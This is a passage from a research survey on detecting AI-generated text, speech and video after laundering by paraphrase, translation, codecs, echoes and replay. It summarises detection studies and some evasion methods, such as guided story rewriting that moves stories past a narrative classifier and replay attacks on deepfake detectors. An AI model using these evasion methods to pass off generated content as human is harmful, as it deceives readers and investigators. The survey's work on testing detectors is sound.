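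Human editing can also change detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing. Editing raised the AI scores from some of its 13 detectors and lowered them from others, but the shift was large enough to matter in practice for only seven.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* took its human texts from public Kazakh sources that predate ChatGPT, but some passages read like machine translation. If a machine did translate them, a detector that flagged their wording as machine-produced would have been right, but the study would have counted the flag as a false accusation.

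## Do signals in the content of a text survive rewriting?

Even if a paraphrase changed every sentence of the Wired feature, its officiant would still be invented. Such inventions help a detector only if AI text often contains them and human text seldom seems to. Among language model errors, researchers have counted references to nonexistent works especially thoroughly.

### Invented references and false facts

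Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They looked up each cited title in two large bibliographic databases, used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of garbled formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in a sample of journal articles, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. They estimate that these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in all of 2025.

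Invented references are a sparse signal for detecting AI text. The arXiv papers average about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% means one invented reference for every eight or nine papers, and nearly nine papers in ten have none. Few papers contain many invented references. The share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references fail to match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth fail rose by 3.6 points.

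A single unmatched reference is also weak evidence that a model wrote the paper containing it. The method estimates a rate for a whole collection and doesn't classify individual references. Even if a model invented the reference, a person may have written the paper and used the model only to find literature. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) adds that inserting a non-existent reference without checking it is indistinguishable from falsification, a recognized form of human misconduct.

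The details of a faulty reference may help a little in telling AI fabrication from human carelessness. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis by Ansari of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Two-thirds were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several fields wrong. A careless person might copy the wrong year, but is less likely to get the title, authors and venue wrong together.

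The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from journal publishing. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Paraphrasing differs from peer review and editing, but it is probably even less likely to correct a reference. Round-trip translation could make a real reference look invented if it changes the wording of the title so that it no longer matches. Anyone who wants to hide the signal can run a reference checker and replace the bad entries without changing the prose.

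The databases are also becoming less reliable. Some invented works now have entries in Google Scholar because papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if several papers have cited it, so an invented title will pass their check once enough papers cite it.

There is little evidence on other false statements. *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text* (2020) compared 5,000 pairs of human and machine-written news articles and found that the two differed in how consistently they handled people, places and other entities. The machine articles came from GROVER, a generator several years older than ChatGPT. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes two ways to automate factual checks. One compares sentences with facts from Wikipedia, and the other turns a document into a graph of entities and relations and looks for inconsistencies.

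*Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection* (2023) lists self-contradiction and factuality among the differences between human and AI writing, but has no automatic measure for either. Most of its texts were under 250 words, which leaves little room for a contradiction. Measurements of how well false facts identify AI text after paraphrasing are even harder to find.

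### Rewriting that changes the meaning

A false claim survives rewriting only if the rewriter doesn't change it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models preserve the meaning of a text when they revise it. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, which the students had revised after comments from an expert. They gave the original drafts and the same comments to three language models, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They then used an encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning.

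By this measure, the students' revisions moved their essays slightly, in various directions. The models moved the essays much further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region that contained no student essays. Even grammar-only edits shifted the essays substantially.

These shifts don't prove that the meaning changed, because such encoders also respond to wording and tone, and some of the expert's comments asked for changes of content. The examples are more convincing. One student concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, the essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. The edit put a near-contradiction into a human essay, which a detector that looks for contradictions could find. Abdulhai and colleagues call such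 changes frequent but give no count, so we don't know how much they weaken the first premise of the argument for semantic signals, that laundering preserves meaning.

They also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who had a model write much of the text were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than those by people without access to one. Neutrality is a content-choice signal rather than a mistake, and researchers have measured content-choice signals far more thoroughly than false facts.

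### How a story is put together

The largest study of content choices, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), covers fiction. It used a language model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting collection, including the originals, has 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

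To turn plots into data, they had GPT-5.1 reduce 600 of the stories to structured outlines, compare the outlines that shared a prompt, and propose multiple-choice questions that would distinguish them. Merging duplicates left 304 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered these for every story, and they trained a classifier built from decision trees to separate human from AI stories using only the answers. For the main test they dropped 47 questions about style, leaving 257 about matters such as subplots, time jumps and endings. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and AI classes.

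| Evidence | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| 257 narrative features | 93.2% |
| 30 core narrative features | 84.8% |
| 39 style features | 85.8% |
| Raw text, trained classifier (ModernBERT) | 99.9% |
| Raw text, Binoculars | 55.9% |

A trained classifier that reads the raw text clearly outperforms the narrative signal on unedited stories, but the narrative result is still strong for a signal that contains no errors. Its balanced accuracy of 93.2% implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.86 between the answers for human and AI stories of this kind, compared with 0.14 in the invented example of a six-fingered hand.

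Many small habits add up to this. The narrator comments on the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories have no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. The widest gap is in how often characters feel emotions mostly in their bodies, such as through a tightening chest or a cold sweat, which happens in 81% of AI stories and 38% of human ones. On its own, that feature would allow a balanced accuracy of only about 71%.

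Some of these features are closer to prose than to plot. A line editor could easily cut a description of a character's chest tightening, for example. Gemini also had the full text when it answered the questions, so the wording may have influenced its answers, although two people who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its answers. The human stories include works by Poe, Dickens and Doyle, so features such as addressing the reader directly may partly separate old fiction from new rather than human from AI.

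Russell and colleagues tested whether the signal survives editing by having Gemini revise 278 of its own stories. Gemini found and rewrote passages with typical faults of AI prose, such as clichés, purple prose and redundant explanation. The narrative classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. But the edits were local and did not require a new ending or a second plot line, so a large drop would have been surprising.

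The experiment also has no results for ModernBERT or the other text-based classifiers on the edited stories, which is the comparison that matters most here. Those classifiers may have failed, or they may have stayed nearly perfect, since Gemini did the rewriting and could have introduced its own typical wording. So the narrative signal survives this kind of editing, but it may not survive any better than word statistics do.

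### Rewriting the whole story

*CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) targets the narrative signal directly. Its system estimates the same 304 features for a story and scores how well they match human and AI writing. It then searches for up to five changes that would move the score furthest towards human, and turns them into instructions on, for example, when to reveal information or how to end the story. A general-purpose language model follows these instructions to rewrite the full story, keeping the premise, main characters, major events and approximate length.

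They tried this on 50 AI stories with three rewriting models. On average, the classifier labeled 47% of the guided rewrites as human, compared with 28% of rewrites that followed the same number of randomly chosen instructions. When the models got only a general prompt to humanize the story, the figure was 19%, and the average story moved slightly further towards the AI side of the classifier's boundary. Someone who simply asks a chatbot to make a story sound human is therefore unlikely to remove the signal.

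The 47% could be too high as a measure of how often story-level revision works, because the model that chose the changes also judged the results, and a different classifier might still recognize many of the rewrites. The 304 features also include the style questions, so some stories may have crossed the boundary because of their prose. The 47% could also be too low, because the search allowed only five changes and the rewriting models made just over half of them.

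As a check independent of the classifier, eight human reviewers read five versions of each of 20 stories and picked the two that most resembled natural human writing. They picked the human originals 73.8% of the time, the guided rewrites 45.6% and the unrevised AI stories 24.4%, where random picking would give 40%. Guided rewriting made the AI stories more convincing, but readers could usually still tell which story a person had written.

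A new ending, or a secret that comes out later, changes the story's content, so the more thorough of these rewrites go beyond laundering in the strict sense. A signal based on content choices can survive every faithful paraphrase and still fail when someone changes the content.

### The order of events

An older method relies on a simpler property of the content, the sequence of events. Tian, Pan and Peng (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, run a program that picks out each event's trigger, the word that marks it, such as "quit" in a report that an executive quit. They train a small language model on trigger sequences from human texts only, and use it to measure how surprising a new sequence is:

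latent perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · log p(z₁, …, zₘ)),

where z₁ to zₘ are the triggers in order. A high value suggests that a machine wrote the text, whereas detectors based on word probabilities look for low surprise.

Unlike the StoryScope editing test, this study ran a word-based detector on the same rewritten texts. These are the AUCs for news articles, with AI versions by GPT-4 and Llama 3:

| How the AI article was made | Fast-DetectGPT | Event sequences |
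| --- | --- | --- |
| Written directly | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Outlined, written, then revised | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| The same, then paraphrased | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| The same, then given synonyms | 0.38 | 0.97 |

On articles that a model wrote in one go, the word-based detector clearly outperformed the event-based one. After paraphrasing, the word-based detector did no better than chance, and after synonym replacement it tended to rate human articles as more likely to be AI-generated than the model's. The event-based detector was unaffected by either change. Its performance depends partly on the order of events. When Tian and colleagues shuffled the event triggers, its AUC on a mixture of all the news articles fell from 0.91 to 0.80.

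This is the most direct evidence that a content signal in text can outlast an artifact signal, but Tian and colleagues paraphrased only 40% of the sentences, and only in the AI texts. Paraphrasing only the AI texts can make a detector look more accurate than it is, as Shill and Nandi showed with DIPPER. That may be why the event-based AUC on scientific paper introductions rose from 0.78 to 0.88 after paraphrasing.

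Triggers are words, so a paraphrase can change them, for example from "quit" to "resigned". Such a swap doesn't change the category of event. When Tian and colleagues used these categories instead of triggers, the AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.85 for film synopses and from 0.91 to 0.75 for news, so some of the method's accuracy probably comes from word choice. The method also needs a fairly long narrative text. With only 128 tokens, the AUC was 0.84 for news and 0.55 for scientific introductions.

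### A case where the words survived

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found nearly the opposite. They had a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewrite AI texts three times to make them sound more human. A trained RoBERTa classifier still flagged 95% of the results. Translating texts from English to French to German and back helped only 2% evade detection. Their event-based detector did badly, and its best AUC on any of five collections was 0.577. Only 7% to 13% of the events survived the rewriting, depending on the measure.

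The 95% detection rate is weak evidence that the artifact signal survived rewriting where the content signal appeared not to, because the classifier also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts at the same threshold. Together, these rates give a balanced accuracy of about 59%. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives, but the classifier then caught only 1.2% of AI texts.

Creanga and Dinu also report an AUC of 1.000 for this classifier in every collection. With that AUC, some threshold should separate the two classes completely, yet they found none that worked well. Both results can be right if they come from different texts, or if the usable threshold lies in a narrow gap between the two thresholds they report. Most of the AI text came from Bloomz, an open model from 2022, so the results may not apply to current generators.

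They suggest that rewriting strengthens the AI signal by making the vocabulary more varied. The number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human value of 0.57. But this ratio tends to be higher in short texts because verbs have fewer chances to repeat, and the rewrites averaged about 18 verbs, compared with 50 in the Bloomz texts and 62 in the human ones. The classifier's average score also fell slightly after rewriting, from 0.9999 to 0.9491, so the rewrites were not easier to detect.

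The conclusion about events is even less certain, because Creanga and Dinu used verbs to represent them. In one of their examples, a rewrite replaced "analyze" and "discover" with "examine" and "reveal". The detector counts both events as lost, although much the same things happen in both versions. Shortening a text to a third of its verbs also removes most of the sequence, even if what remains is faithful to the original. The AUCs by collection also appear to come from texts that had not been rewritten, in which case the signal was weak even before rewriting.

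Tian and colleagues had already tried plain verbs, which gave AUCs of 0.80 for film synopses and 0.64 for news, compared with 0.98 and 0.91 for event triggers. The counter-case is therefore good evidence against using verb sequences but weak evidence against using events. It does agree with the earlier study on academic prose, where neither verbs nor triggers worked well.

### Telling one model from another

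If content habits survive rewriting, they should also identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, translate or summarize all the answers and repeated the test. They did the same with four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

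| Version of the text | Five chat models | Four base models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.8% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% |

Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, so the table measures how much evidence remains for someone who knows how the text was rewritten and has plenty of examples. A detector trained only on the originals could do much worse, and a classifier for English answers would be little use on Chinese ones. The experiment also included no human text, so it doesn't show whether the habits that distinguish Claude from Grok would distinguish either model from people.

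Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning identifies the source better than exact word choice does. Layout could also explain why the classifier still works after rewriting. When they masked every word and kept only headings, lists, bold type and similar formatting, the classifier still identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time. A paraphrase or translation can keep that layout, along with the approximate length of the answer. Consistent with this, paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 16 points for base models, which write mostly plain text, and by six for chat models.

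A paraphrase may also keep some of the vocabulary, and vocabulary alone is enough for high accuracy. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of the original answers were in random order. A one-paragraph summary removes most of the layout and much of the wording, so the 58.1% accuracy on summaries is probably closer to what the content contributes. That is nearly three times chance, but far below the 91% on paraphrased answers.

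### Readers who know AI prose

Experienced readers can use every kind of clue at once. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often use language models for writing and editing to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Half were, and each of these had the same title as one of the human articles. The readers received no training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article.

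Two sets of 60 articles were used to test whether AI-generated text could evade detection. In one set, GPT-4o wrote the AI articles, which then went through an extra round of paraphrasing. In the other, OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the AI articles with instructions to make them seem human. The table gives the share of articles flagged as AI-generated.

| Judge | AI: paraphrased | Human: same set | AI: humanized | Human: same set |
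| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0% | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 60.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 56.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o with a guide | 100% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Each set had 30 AI articles, so a perfect score is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The vote also hides differences between the experts, one of whom caught 93% of the paraphrased articles but none of the humanized ones. Experience with AI writing seems essential, because four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance on unaltered AI articles.

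The experts' success doesn't show that they relied on content, because the clue they mentioned most often was vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", followed by formulaic structure and a lack of originality. A language model that paraphrases an article can add as many of these words as it removes. With o1-pro, the experts paid more attention to signs of human writing, but one of those signs was also wording, since people repeat "says" while AI articles switch between "notes" and "explains".

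Formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings are choices of content, so they would probably survive a paraphrase. But Russell and colleagues didn't measure how well readers do with those clues alone. The last row of the table suggests that knowing the clues isn't enough, since GPT-4o missed nearly all the humanized articles even with a guide compiled from the experts' explanations.

The study used only human articles in their original form. Paraphrasing a journalist's article in the same way might have given it the same vocabulary, and there is no estimate of how often the experts would then have mistaken it for AI writing. The tests of StoryScope's narrative features and of event sequences have the same gap because they also rewrote only AI texts.

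## Does the comparison hold for speech and video?

Speech and video unfold over time, so generators can make more kinds of mistakes, such as a breath in the middle of a word or a ball that slows down in mid-air. Codecs can also discard more data, because each moment of a recording usually resembles the one before.

### How a fake voice gets its traces

*Pitch Imperfect* (Warren, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages of voice cloning. One network summarizes the target's voice. A second turns text into a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment, and a third, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform. The vocoder has to do two things regardless of what the voice says. It has to invent phase, which this kind of spectrogram leaves out, and it has to expand the spectrogram's coarse grid into thousands of samples per second, which can leave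 regular patterns, as enlarging an image does.

A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 samples per second, so it can represent frequencies only up to 4 kHz, half the range of the recordings researchers normally use. MP3 rounds the strength of each frequency component, most coarsely where a louder sound masks the error. Opus, a codec for internet calls, does much the same at high bitrates. For speech at low bitrates, it stores a simple model of the vocal tract and a rough correction, so the decoder partly resynthesizes the voice. Background noise also hides the faintest traces that a generator leaves in the audio.

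Playing a fake through a loudspeaker and recording it again is the audio counterpart of photographing a print. If the original has the spectrum X(f), the new recording has roughly the spectrum

Y(f) = H(f)X(f) + N(f),

where N is noise and H combines the effects of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. Echoes make H vary sharply from one frequency to the next, and they smear each sound over the following ones.

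### Codecs, noise and replay

Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. Researchers find a new threshold for each condition, so the EER, like AUC, doesn't show how a detector would perform at a fixed threshold.

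In *Is Audio Spoof Detection Robust to Laundering Attacks?*, Ali, Subramani and colleagues (2024) built the ASVspoof Laundered Database by laundering every recording, real and fake, in a standard 2019 test set. They tested seven detectors trained only on clean speech. Of the three below, AASIST and RawNet2 work directly on the waveform, while OC-Softmax learns a tight boundary around real speech and flags whatever falls outside it.

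| Processing | AASIST | RawNet2 | OC-Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| MP3, 64 kbit/s | 0.9% | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| MP3, 16 kbit/s | 1.6% | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| Resampled to 8 kHz | 4.6% | 3.8% | 30.4% |
| Crowd noise, much quieter than the voice | 2.3% | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Crowd noise, as loud as the voice | 33.4% | 27.0% | 34.3% |
| Short echo (0.3 seconds) | 36.4% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
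| Long echo (0.9 seconds) | 58.9% | 43.0% | 22.0% |

Heavy MP3 compression hardly affected the two waveform detectors, and halving the sampling rate didn't hurt RawNet2, so plenty of evidence can remain within telephone bandwidth. Echoes hurt detection far more. Resampling to 44.1 kHz should remove almost nothing, but it raised AASIST's EER to about 25%, so a higher error rate doesn't always mean the evidence is gone.

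Real rooms have a similar effect. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) replayed real and generated speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Their best detector's EER rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. At a fixed cut-off, it still accepted 97.7% of real recordings, but the share of fakes it caught fell from 100% to 59.4% for one generator and from 82.6% to 40.7% for another.

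Adding mild noise instead of replaying the files changed these detection rates by at most about three points, so noise alone doesn't explain the loss. Retraining with echoes measured in the same rooms lowered the EER to 11.0%, but a defender would not normally have those measurements.

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) introduced a harder collection, with crowdsourced voices and fakes optimized to fool detectors. Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024), in *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, trained AASIST with laundered copies of some ASVspoof 5 recordings. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) tested detectors built on large pretrained speech models, including the XLS-R detector below. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) identifies the codecs on which its own detector performed worst, which are the last four in the table.

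| Codec | AASIST | XLS-R detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| MP3 | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Opus, 8 kHz | 32.5% | 5.4% |
| Speex, 8 kHz | 29.3% | 5.0% |
| EnCodec | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| MP3, then EnCodec | 27.7% | 16.3% |

The pretrained model makes far fewer errors, but it does worst on speech compressed with EnCodec, a neural codec, rather than on telephone-bandwidth speech. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) attributes almost all its errors on this collection to real speech that a codec had compressed. It also says that only the real speech was compressed, which would make the test unfair, but *Spooftral* (2026) describes codecs applied to both real and generated speech.

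Codecs now degrade detection less on this collection. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), the EER was between 2.9% and 3.5% for ten codec conditions and 4.5% for the eleventh. It varied more with the forgery method, from 0.5% to 7.7%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own detector, reports an EER of 0.14% for the whole collection.

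### Real speech through a neural codec

A neural codec resembles JPEG AI. Its encoder turns speech into a sequence of codes from a learned list, and its decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. Many recent speech generators generate these codes directly, much as a language model generates tokens, and pass them to the same kind of decoder. A real voice sent through EnCodec and a fake voice generated with EnCodec therefore both carry traces of the same decoder.

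In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors on fakes from four generators of this kind. The detectors' EERs were 10.7% and 10.0% when the real speech was ordinary recordings, and 22.1% and 20.7% when it had passed through neural codecs. The first detector had learned to treat particular decoders as evidence of forgery. Its EER was 31.0% when the real speech came through Mimi and 24.5% when it came through EnCodec, both of which had produced training fakes, but 10.9% for XCodec2, which had not.

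Training on real speech coded with Mimi and labelled as real cut the first detector's EER on coded speech to 11.3%. But its EER on fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi, rose from 7.5% to 14.3%. Training the same way with EnCodec did not cause a similar rise for the generator that uses EnCodec.

If every real and fake recording went through the same decoder, any remaining evidence would have to come from the codes, which carry the words, their timing and the tone of voice. Higher-level cues might then be especially useful.

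### Breath, pitch and emotion

People breathe where a sentence allows it, raise their pitch to turn a statement into a question, and sound upset about bad news. If a synthetic voice gets this wrong, an MP3 file should preserve the mistake. But most of the detectors described below measure properties of the voice itself, not whether the delivery fits the words. These properties include jitter and shimmer, which are small differences in length and loudness, respectively, between one vibration of the vocal cords and the next. Even pitch can be hard to measure after laundering, because the software for extracting it is generally unreliable in noise (*Audio Deepfake Detection*, 2023).

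In *Combining Automatic Speaker Verification and Prosody Analysis for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Attorresi, Salvi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such features survive re-encoding. Their detector, ProsoSpeaker, combines a summary of the speaker's identity from one network with a summary of prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation) from another. They expected these "semantic" features to survive compression. The EER rose from 5.2% on the original files to 7.0% after MP3 compression at 128 kbit/s and 9.8% at 32 kbit/s.

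Attorresi and colleagues consider this robust, but they didn't compress the files for the artifact detectors they used as baselines. The Laundered Database provides some of the missing results, because it starts from the same 2019 test set. At 16 kbit/s, half the lowest bitrate used to test ProsoSpeaker, RawNet2's EER was no higher than on the originals, and AASIST's rose by less than one point. The comparison isn't controlled, because the compression software and training data differed, but it doesn't support the idea that ProsoSpeaker is robust because of semantics.

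Prosody also helps detect only some fakes. On its own, it gave an EER of 8.6% for text-to-speech but 30.0% for voice conversion, which changes the voice in a real recording and can keep the original speaker's delivery. ProsoSpeaker recognized as fake only half the recordings from an IBM generator designed for expressive speech. Better intonation could therefore weaken this cue even in clean files.

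Breathing gives mixed results as a signal of fake speech. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (2024) reports perfect separation of real and fake speech on its own collection from the web. *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Staněk, Frič and colleagues, 2026) used 36 measures of breathing, voice and timing on a larger mixture of collections. The best equal error rate was 21.4%, and 32.8% on a dataset left out of training. The method needs at least 14 seconds of speech, and the study gives no separate results for re-encoded recordings.

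Breaths are quiet and sound like noise, so a phone's noise suppression could remove them from a real call and make the caller seem synthetic to a detector that relies on them. *BreathNet* (2026) uses breaths to guide the training of a pretrained speech model, so its results don't isolate the effect of breathing from that of other traces. Emotion-based detectors, which classify the output of an emotion-recognition system, may also lose their signal after laundering, but tests of them on re-encoded speech are hard to find.

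### Both kinds of speech signal on the same recordings

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, come closest to a direct comparison. They trained three detectors on clean speech and tested them on recordings that the ASVspoof 2021 organizers had sent through telephone and internet channels. The detectors were AASIST, one that used 36 measurements, seven of them related to prosody, and one that used only four measures of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. The table adds E2E-SD, an artifact detector from *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) that was also trained without codecs.

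| Channel | E2E-SD | AASIST | 36 measurements | First formant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No codec | 4.0% | 23.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| G.722 (wideband calls) | 5.7% | 26.0% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| G.711 A-law (telephone) | 14.6% | 23.9% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| Opus | 26.2% | 36.8% | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Telephone network, end to end | 32.5% | 46.7% | 31.1% | 21.6% |
| GSM (mobile) | 41.9% | 35.8% | 24.1% | 22.3% |

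The first formant is a robust but weak cue, like the six-fingered hand in the invented example. E2E-SD performs far better than the formant on clean speech but far worse after GSM compression. The formant probably survives compression because it lies mostly between 200 and 1,200 Hz, well within telephone range. However, it is a physical property of the voice rather than a semantic error, and none of the seven prosodic measurements strongly separated real from fake speech, even on clean files.

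AASIST may also be too weak a baseline for a fair comparison. Its EER was 1.7% on the 2019 test set but 23.7% on the 2021 recordings without a codec. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute the increase to unfamiliar forgery methods, but both sets use the methods labelled A07 to A19, and E2E-SD had an EER of only 4.0% on the same uncoded recordings. They also note that pretrained speech models trained on altered copies can reach an EER below 1%.

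Warren and colleagues also compared detectors on a part of ASVspoof 2021 that uses media codecs. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), some of its files went through two different codecs in a row to imitate reposting from one website to another. A detector using six measures of pitch and voice quality had an EER of 24.7%, about the same as established detectors. Its accuracy was 93%, which must reflect unequal numbers of real and fake files, because no cut-off could give that accuracy with that EER if the numbers were equal.

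Researchers have tested both artifact and higher-level speech signals on the same laundered files, if "higher-level" is defined broadly. These tests did not include a detector that checks whether the tone of voice fits the words.

### What H.264 does to a generated video

H.264, a widely used video codec, stores a complete picture only now and then. For most frames, it predicts each block from a similar block in another frame, shifted to follow the motion, and stores a correction:

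residual = actual block − predicted block.

The encoder transforms and rounds this residual much as JPEG does with a block of pixels. If a generator makes a patch of wall flicker slightly, the whole residual may round to zero, and the decoder then repeats the old patch. This removes the flicker, along with the sensor noise that would distinguish a real camera.

In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in videos from the generator OpenSora-Plan. Before compression, the videos' spectra had both spatial and temporal peaks. H.264 compression removed all the temporal peaks and most of the spatial ones. It also added horizontal and vertical peaks, which appear in real videos too. Some diagonal peaks at medium to high frequencies survived. The other generators they examined showed the same tendency.

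They designed their training to make a detector use those diagonal patterns. They paired real videos with fakes from one generator, Pyramid Flow, and with copies that had passed through its autoencoder. In some training copies, they replaced a fake's coarse, horizontal or vertical patterns with those of the matching real video, but never the diagonal ones.

On four recent generators, ordinary training gave a balanced accuracy of 71.0%. Adding the autoencoder copies raised it to 88.2%, and swapping patterns raised it to 91.8%. The AUC rose only from 0.947 to 0.987, so much of the improvement came from scores that fit the default cut-off better. Across 15 generators, the detector averaged 94.3%, compared with 85.2% for the best competing detector retrained on Pyramid Flow. Corvi and colleagues used H.264 for both the real and fake videos in their new test set, so a detector couldn't use the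 file format to tell them apart.

Training only one layer on a frozen DINOv2 gave 78.8% on the four generators, 13 points lower than training the whole network. Frozen encoders have done better on images, although the best image results came from the newer DINOv3.

*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) measures the effect of compression more directly by re-encoding real and fake videos with H.264 at three strengths, without retraining the detector. On one collection, which includes videos from Google's Veo 2, the AUC hardly changed from 0.97. On another, it fell gradually, but the average was still above 0.92 at the strongest setting.

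### Broken physics and mismatched mouths

Corvi and colleagues avoid relying on visible mistakes because they expect these to disappear as generators improve. *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2025) argues instead that highly realistic videos can still break physical laws. Its detector, NSG-VD, compares features of how a suspect video changes in space and time with those of real videos. *MotionPhys* (2026) tracks moving points and looks for physically inconsistent motion. It reached 78.5% accuracy on the GenBuster++ benchmark, more than any method it was compared with. Most detectors based on multimodal language models did reasonably well on real videos but missed many fakes.

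If a thrown ball changes direction in mid-air, that error should survive H.264 compression, because the codec has to preserve large movements to keep the video watchable. Small irregularities in motion are more likely to be lost, since the codec may replace a block with a shifted copy of an earlier one. As with the geometric classifiers for images, a detector may also be responding to a content-choice signal, such as frequent slow, smooth camera movements.

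It is hard to find a video test that runs an artifact detector and a physics-based detector through the same series of H.264 settings. A benchmark score such as 78.5% doesn't show how a detector's performance changes with compression. The existing video tests are also limited by the age of their generators, which include Sora, Veo 2 and Wan 2.1, all released by early 2025.

Developers are also trying to remove the mistakes. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (Hao, Chen and Mian, 2025) reports that video generators still produce motion that violates physical laws. Its method describes the wrong behaviour in a second prompt and steers the generator away from it. In *Proprio* (2026), a generator scores its own videos, and those it selects are generally more plausible than randomly chosen ones, even among videos with similar amounts of motion.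 A forger could discard the least convincing attempts in the same way.

Mismatches between mouth and sound are easier to define. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a check based on the sounds *m*, *b* and *p*, which require a speaker's lips to close. If the lips stay open, something is wrong with the video or its soundtrack. The fault is in the content, but it may last only a tenth of a second, or two to three frames at 25 frames per second. Halving the frame rate could leave a single frame to check, and shrinking the video could hide the gap between the lips of a distant face.

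Processing can also create this fault in a genuine video. If re-encoding delays the sound by three frames, the lips may have opened again by the time the viewer hears the *b*. A constant delay is easy to correct by shifting the soundtrack before checking individual sounds. Dubbing is harder to allow for, because the mouth and the voice are both real but belong to different performances.

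## Does combining the two kinds of signal help?

Most of the experiments so far compare one kind of signal with the other, but a detector can also use both. Combining them helps only if they fail on different items, because a second signal that misses the same fakes adds nothing. The detector must also identify which signal is more reliable for each item, because laundering can make a normally reliable signal misleading.

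Six invented images illustrate this. A score above zero means "fake". Recompression does not change the content detector's scores. The artifact detector is more accurate on clean files but, like NPR after JPEG compression, it classifies every recompressed image as real.

| Image | Content | Artifact, clean | Average, clean | Artifact, recompressed | Average, recompressed | Weighted, recompressed |
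| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake A | 3 | −1 | 1 | −4 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
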